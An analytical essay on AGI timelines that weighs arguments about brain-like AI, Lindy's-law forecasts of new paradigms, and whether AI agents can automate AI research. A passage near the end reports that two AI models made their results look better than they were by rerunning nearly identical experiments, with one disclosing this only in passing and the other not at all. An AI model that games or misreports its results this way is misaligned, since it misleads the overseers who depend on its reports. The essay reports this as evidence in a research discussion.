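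Researchers' estimates of how fast language models improve range from 1.3 to 10 times a year. At those rates, closing the thousandfold gap would take between three and 26 years. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that such rates don't carry over to a brain-like algorithm. He attributes whatever long series of improvements language models have had to their reliance on huge amounts of data and compute, which such an algorithm wouldn't share. But if the first version of it needed as much compute as GPT-4, it would share at least part of that reliance.

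Greenblatt also expects engineers to combine an early version with existing methods. They could train it to imitate human text, perhaps using 10²⁶ FLOP, or attach it to a language model. Either would make a weak version useful sooner, so progress through the human range would look more gradual.

Byrnes thinks imitation would do more harm than good. He imagines installing a module in a person's brain that makes her repeat whatever she hears others say in the same situation. She would lose the habit of asking what they meant, and would probably learn less. Greenblatt replied that language models don't just repeat, since training on miscellaneous code makes them better at many other things, and that people also learn from other people, whatever one calls the process. He thinks the important question is whether engineers can find some way to use human data, even if the brain's own algorithm can't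 use it directly.

The record mostly supports Greenblatt here. AlphaGo, which learned from human games, beat a professional two years before AlphaGo Zero showed that human games weren't needed. The first state-space models to beat a transformer at eight billion parameters contained some attention layers. In both cases, engineers got strong results from a mixture before they had a pure version, or without ever getting one. Byrnes also answers that his two years wouldn't start with a mixture that is no better than a language model. This defends the two-year figure, but it also means that people could have a long warning before the two years begin.

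### Twenty innovations or one

Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that were each useful on their own, because evolution keeps a change only if it helps at the time. If there are 20, a number the commenter admits to making up, researchers might find a few and build an early AGI that is extremely expensive to run, or only as capable as an unskilled worker. Each of the others could still take a lot of work. The genome has room for 20 such innovations, and the algorithm could include them even if its core is simple.

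The commenter allows that one innovation might supply most of the value. A different reply on the same page gives another reason the commenter's argument might not hold. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position, because they needn't find its parts in the order evolution added them. In line with Marblestone's point about mice, the same reply suggests that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental ideas, and that much of the later evolution may have gone into problems like supplying a bigger brain with blood.

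Byrnes accepts that a brain-like AI will work badly before it works well. But he expects it to become impressive only when it is nearly complete, because even the early achievements would require the parts still missing. He also doesn't expect engineers to gain much by adding separate parts of the brain to language models. He thinks the cortex is what matters, and that AI researchers already know about the brain's other methods, such as learning from errors in its own predictions of reward.

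The commenter's response is about the weakest point in the forecast. Even if reaching an early AGI takes a lot of work, that doesn't mean the rest will take little. Byrnes's 30 person-years would allow three person-years for each of the last ten innovations. The ten main steps in the LSTM's development took 25 years, although slow computers and a lack of interest caused much of the delay.

Past methods give mixed evidence on whether an incomplete version would be useful. LeCun's 1989 network could read digits even though it made about two and a half times as many mistakes as it had to, and the LSTM worked on separate sequences before it had a forget gate. Those cases favour the commenter. But the linear recurrent network of Orvieto and colleagues did no better than chance on the hardest long-sequence task until two settings were both right, which is the kind of jump Byrnes has in mind. Looking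 only at that task would also have hidden progress, because the network was already doing well on easier ones.

Another critic of Byrnes, who had worked in a lab that built detailed models of the cortex, doubted that the cortex's algorithm would be far more efficient than language models on today's chips. The cortex processes information locally, in living tissue, whereas engineers designed language models for the computers that run them. Byrnes replied that researchers are already making such algorithms run efficiently while they work on toy models. That is plausible for speed on a given chip, but capsule networks still ran badly on graphics processors years after researchers began working on them.

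Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much compute the first impressive version would need. If it needs 40 chips for two weeks, a small team can try dozens of improvements in a row, and needing even 20 innovations might not delay it for long. If it needs a GPT-4-sized run, each attempt is expensive, only large companies can make many of them, and outsiders have more time to notice. Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about whether brain-like AGI is the most likely successor to language models. Greenblatt puts the probability below 50%, even if the successor is very different from language models.

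### How long the wait for a new paradigm might be

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks that if AGI needs a new paradigm, the wait depends on how different that paradigm has to be. He disagrees with people who conclude that AGI must be far away just because it needs a new paradigm.

He used Lindy's Law to estimate a nine-year wait for an advance as big as the transformer, but the rule also implies a substantial chance of a much shorter wait. In its simplest version, if the last such advance is *t* years old, the chance of waiting more than *s* years for the next is *t* / (*t* + *s*). For *t* = 9 and *s* = 3, that is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the next advance arrives within three years.

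| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | about 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander makes the calculation only for the first two rows. He expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning, so he sees no need to go further back. The forecast depends heavily on that judgment, as the third row, with the earliest networks of several layers, shows. Byrnes describes the brain's algorithm as a very different kind of learning, and someone who thought it was as far from today's methods as the perceptron was from its predecessors would get a much longer forecast from the same rule. A single elapsed time is also very weak evidence. Alexander treats the result as an upper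 bound because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and because he expects even faster growth once AI can contribute.

He considers whether the new paradigm would take years to mature. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but by his account most of that time went into scaling up. A lab that adopted a new method in 2030 could almost immediately give it enough compute for a model the size of a human brain.

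This argument is more persuasive about hardware than about methods. OpenAI released ChatGPT two and a half years after scaling up to GPT-3. Alexander's list of landmarks includes training with human feedback in 2022 and reasoning at length in 2024. Both came after much of the scaling, and both took more than additional chips. A new paradigm might need similar advances of its own.

Alexander and Byrnes also disagree about how the change would happen. Alexander expects laboratories to avoid risky alternatives while larger language models keep improving. If that improvement stopped, he thinks laboratories would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, then resume progress from where language models left off, at about the same rate. Byrnes expects the new method to jump far ahead of language models, with far less compute. Both think large companies may neglect the idea until late,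 in which case much of its first interval would pass unnoticed.

### Whether AI agents can do the tuning

All these estimates might be too long if AI can now do much of the work. Routine search is the easiest part to automate. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to Karpathy's nanochat in two days. It found about 20 that together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he hadn't found them by hand.

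Such a search is practical because each trial takes only minutes. With two-week runs, 700 trials in a row would take 27 years. An agent could shorten that by choosing better trials, designing smaller ones that give the same answer, or running many at once, but not by thinking faster. Agents would therefore help most if Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm needs little compute.

People still found most of the improvements in the nanoGPT speedrun, the best-known contest of this kind, in which competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Across 77 records since May 2024, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4, a factor of about 32. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts only four records credited partly to AI, all of them recent. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 unattended runs by 18 AI models on a version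 of the contest that concerns optimizers. Each run used eight Nvidia H200 chips, and some lasted eight days. The company isn't strongly confident that methods developed this way would work in large training runs.

Agents also tend to adjust settings when a deeper change would help more. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), 263 submissions by coding agents made measurable changes to training programs:

| What the agent changed | Submissions | Average score |
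|---|---|---|
| Only how the run was set up, such as its budget or hyperparameters | 141 | 0.126 |
| How the model learned, such as its loss function, update rule or choice of data | 122 | 0.226 |

Changes to learning brought nearly twice the improvement. The agents chose their own approach, so part of the gap may reflect better agents making bolder choices. Newer models do seem bolder. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on a single chip. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their speedup from tuning the training schedule, while the later Claude Fable 5 also made new changes.

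Inventing a new training method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could match a recent human invention they had never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each got a strong existing baseline and 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, but no internet access. They had to think of an idea, program it, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

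On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the methods were compared at equal running time. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol copied. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by rerunning nearly identical experiments, which creates more chances to get a high score by luck. Both had described this problem in their notes. If chance alone typically moves a result by one point either way, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Anyone who relied on such agents to tune a new algorithm would have to repeat the important experiments, which would take up some of the time saved.

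More recent models had an advantage because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without attribution. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so implementing the idea was difficult, as well as having it. Engineers would likewise have to implement a newly discovered brain algorithm.

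These results are already becoming outdated. On November 20, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes an agent doing a whole stage of a real model's development. It also cites Anthropic's statement that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. If that also holds for a new paradigm, agents could do much of the tuning once people had supplied the main idea. But the strongest public models still fall short of a human colleague in another Epoch test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*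 (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects language models to help find the next paradigm, but only as research tools like Google and the programming library PyTorch. He predicts that they will never become autonomous researchers comparable to people.

In the same essay, Byrnes responded to some critics' argument that if a much better kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it by now. He pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. A million-dollar prize hadn't produced a proof, he wrote, and a proof could be elegant and still be very hard to find. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026.

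That leaves his original argument intact, because a valuable idea did go undiscovered for more than a century and a half before someone found it. But the proof counts heavily against treating language models as ordinary tools, since mathematicians had had search engines and programming libraries for decades without these leading to a proof. Byrnes can no longer assume that finding a deep and elusive idea is beyond language models. He could still maintain that they will never found and run a large company, or spend years developing a new field from its own discoveries, since one proof doesn't test either.

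If they can find the brain's algorithm, or something equally good, the wait could be shorter than his 5 to 25 years. He has said he isn't sure it matters to his argument who makes the discovery, because he is mainly concerned with what happens afterward. But who makes it could greatly affect whether anyone anticipates it. The companies with the best models and the most chips would be more likely than an obscure group to find the algorithm first, and they could tune it with thousands of agents. Greenblatt, too, thinks the pieces are less unlikely to come together suddenly once AI can automate AI research.

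Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. An AI can therefore make a huge number of attempts and discard the failures with certainty. To judge a new learning algorithm, it has to train something with it, and a poor result might mean the idea is wrong, a setting is wrong or the run was too small.
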